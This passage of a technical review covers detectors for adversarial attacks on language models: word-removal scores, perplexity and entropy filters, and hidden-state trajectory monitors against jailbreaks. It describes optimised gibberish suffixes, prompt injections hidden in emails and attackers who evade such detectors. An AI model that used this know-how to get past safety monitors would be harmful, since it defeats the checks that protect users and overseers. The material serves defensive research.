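The word-frequency detector looks for rare words, which suits PWWS but not subtler attacks. Every method did worse on short reviews.

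These attacks stopped as soon as the label changed. When attackers continued until the representation was closer to the wrong class, the AUC on long reviews fell from 0.977 to 0.947 for BERT and from 0.986 to 0.929 for RoBERTa. Perplexity became better at detecting the same RoBERTa attacks, with its AUC rising from 0.784 to 0.844, because the attackers had to change more words. Attackers with full access to the model could evade the density score, but their texts were less grammatical and strayed further from the original meaning.

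### Removing one word at a time

Mosca and colleagues measure how the logits react when a word disappears, much as Roth and colleagues measured how they react to noise in an image. Let y be the class the model chooses for the full text, and Z(x∖i) the logits after an "unknown" token replaces word i. The score of the word is the lead that y keeps without it:

WDR(i) = Z_y(x∖i) − max_{z≠y} Z_z(x∖i)

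A negative score means that removing the word changes the prediction. In one example, the attack replaces "worst" and "sick" in a hostile film review with "tough" and "silly", and the classifier then labels the review positive.

| Word removed | Lead of the chosen class, original ("negative") | Lead of the chosen class, attacked ("positive") |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
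| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |

The original review has plenty of evidence that the writer hated the film, so its label doesn't depend on any single word. The attacked review's wrong label depends on both replacement words, and removing either one restores the correct label.

A small classifier uses the sorted scores of all the words to classify the text as adversarial or not. It was trained on 3,000 reviews, half of them attacked with PWWS. It caught 95% of new PWWS attacks but wrongly flagged 10.5% of ordinary reviews. A stricter setting caught 98% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 18% of ordinary reviews. Without retraining, the classifier also worked on other attacks, datasets and models, and beat the word-frequency detector in 22 of 28 comparisons.

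The test did much worse on short reviews, where its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 92 to 74 out of 100. In a ten-word review, a single word may well decide the label even without an attack. The test also needs a lot of computation because it runs the model once for every word. Mosca and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, and they expect that new attacks could avoid relying on just a few words.

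### Perplexity and next-token entropy

A language model reads a prompt token by token and at each position gives a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of this distribution measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the next token. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens were that actually came. For a prompt of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | earlier tokens) )

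Suppose that after "the cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.9 and ten other words 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.56 nats whichever word follows. The next word adds 0.11 to the sum in the perplexity formula if it is "mat" and 4.6 if it is one of the other ten. A prompt of four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of 2.8, about the same as if each token had been one of three equally likely options. If the last token had a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity would be 20.

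Some attacks on chatbots use an optimiser to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The optimiser chooses tokens for their effect on the answer, not for how well they follow one another, so the string is usually gibberish. For comparison, tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would have an average negative log-probability of at least ln 32,000, or 10.4, under a language model. A hostile prompt written in fluent English doesn't stand out in this way, because a request for instructions to build a weapon can be as grammatical as a request for a cake recipe, with words about as predictable.

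Perplexity measures fluency, not meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexity of three sentences under GPT-2, an early language model. Changing "This film is good" to "This film is bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only from 137 to 237, while the harmless typo in "This film is goodd" raises it to 1,045.

Jain and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on five chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among a collection of plain harmful requests, so the filter lets all of those requests through by design. It caught every optimised adversarial string on four of the models and 99% on the fifth. It also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and 9% in a version that checks ten tokens at a time so that a short strange passage stands out. They consider this rate too high to reject flagged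 prompts outright and suggest passing them to a further check.

A perplexity filter does little to stop readable attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Three automated attacks that were not designed to evade a perplexity filter succeeded against Gemini 2.0 with the filter on in 65%, 98% and 99.8% of attempts.

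### Entropy across the tokens of a prompt

Next-token entropy might still reveal a fluent hostile prompt. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (*What Intermediate Layers Know*, 2026) computed it at every position of a prompt and at eight layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They got probabilities from middle layers with the logit lens, which multiplies a layer's representation by the matrix that normally produces the final logits.

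They compared the average entropy with its trend along the prompt. One measure of trend, Kendall's τ, is calculated by counting the pairs of positions where entropy is higher at the later one, subtracting the pairs where it is lower, and dividing by the total number of pairs. For entropies of 5, 4, 4.5 and 2, one pair rises and five fall, so τ is −0.67. Reversing the order changes τ to +0.67 but leaves the average the same. A simpler measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens where entropy moves in the expected direction.

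The trend was a more consistent signal than average entropy. In one comparison of harmful requests with ordinary ones, the AUC of average entropy was 0.67 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen and 0.62 for Gemma, while the AUC of τ was about 0.8 for all three. Over six such comparisons, monotonicity averaged 0.941 for Llama and Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. These results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through each model. At the last layer, the AUC of τ for Gemma fell from 0.80 to 0.46.

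As with images, the defender has to know in advance whether entropy will rise or fall. Entropy tended to fall over the course of harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but to rise in Gemma.

The choice of harmless prompts matters even more. When Nikolenko and colleagues used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the average AUC of monotonicity dropped to 0.35 for Llama and Qwen and 0.44 for Gemma, so the score tended to rank the harmless prompts as more suspicious. They conclude that the score responds to how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. Prompt length or topic could explain part of the good results, since they have not yet compared the score with detectors based on either. They took their harmful prompts from standard benchmarks and did not check whether any of them would make a model misbehave. They also report no false positive rate at a fixed threshold,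 so it isn't clear how many ordinary prompts a working detector would reject.

### Distances between hidden states

Other detectors follow the representation itself, which papers on language models call the hidden state. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its safety training taught it to refuse. They keep 800 harmless and 800 openly harmful prompts for reference. At each layer, they rank these by distance from the new prompt and average the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. The average is 5.5 if the ten closest prompts are all harmless, and 25.5 if the 20 closest are harmful and the next ten are harmless. They then run an anomaly detector, trained only on harmless prompts, on the sequence of averages across the layers.

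Ranks don't depend on a bandwidth or on the scale of the activations, which avoids one problem with kernel density. The table gives results for Llama 2, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of about 5% on ordinary prompts. The last column covers harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged |
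|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour ranks at all layers | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| Similarity to the direction of refusals | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| Classifier on the last layer | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| Second language model as judge | 99% | 4% | 55% |

A detector with a low false positive rate on ordinary prompts can still have a very high one on sensitive topics. The comparison somewhat favours the neighbour ranks, because a quarter of their harmless reference prompts come from the same benchmark as the alarming test prompts. Adding such prompts to the last-layer classifier's training data reduced its false positive rate only to 27%, and it then caught just 23% of the jailbreaks. Even a 5% false positive rate is high for a busy service where jailbreaks are rare, because almost every alarm would be false.

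Attackers who optimise against detectors based on hidden states have evaded them too, as Zhang and colleagues found for several earlier designs.

A detector can also run while the model answers. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a jailbreak may look harmless as a prompt, but that the hidden states move towards those of harmful requests as the model writes a harmful reply. For each new token, they subtract the Mahalanobis distance to a cluster of harmful instructions from the distance to a cluster of harmless ones, then smooth the result over recent tokens. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and prompts the same model to judge whether the exchange is safe.

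Across 12 kinds of jailbreak and four models, this reduced the average success rate from 52–75% to 2–10%. The distances alone would be a poor detector, because they raised the false positive rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 percentage points. With the second check, the increase was about 1 point.

Asking the model every 40 tokens, without measuring any distances, also raised false positives by 1 point, but it added 750 milliseconds per reply instead of 190. Using the hidden states to decide when to ask therefore saves time, and the model's own judgement keeps false positives down. Liu and colleagues don't report how many attacks the regular checks would have caught, so it is unclear whether measuring distances also improves detection.
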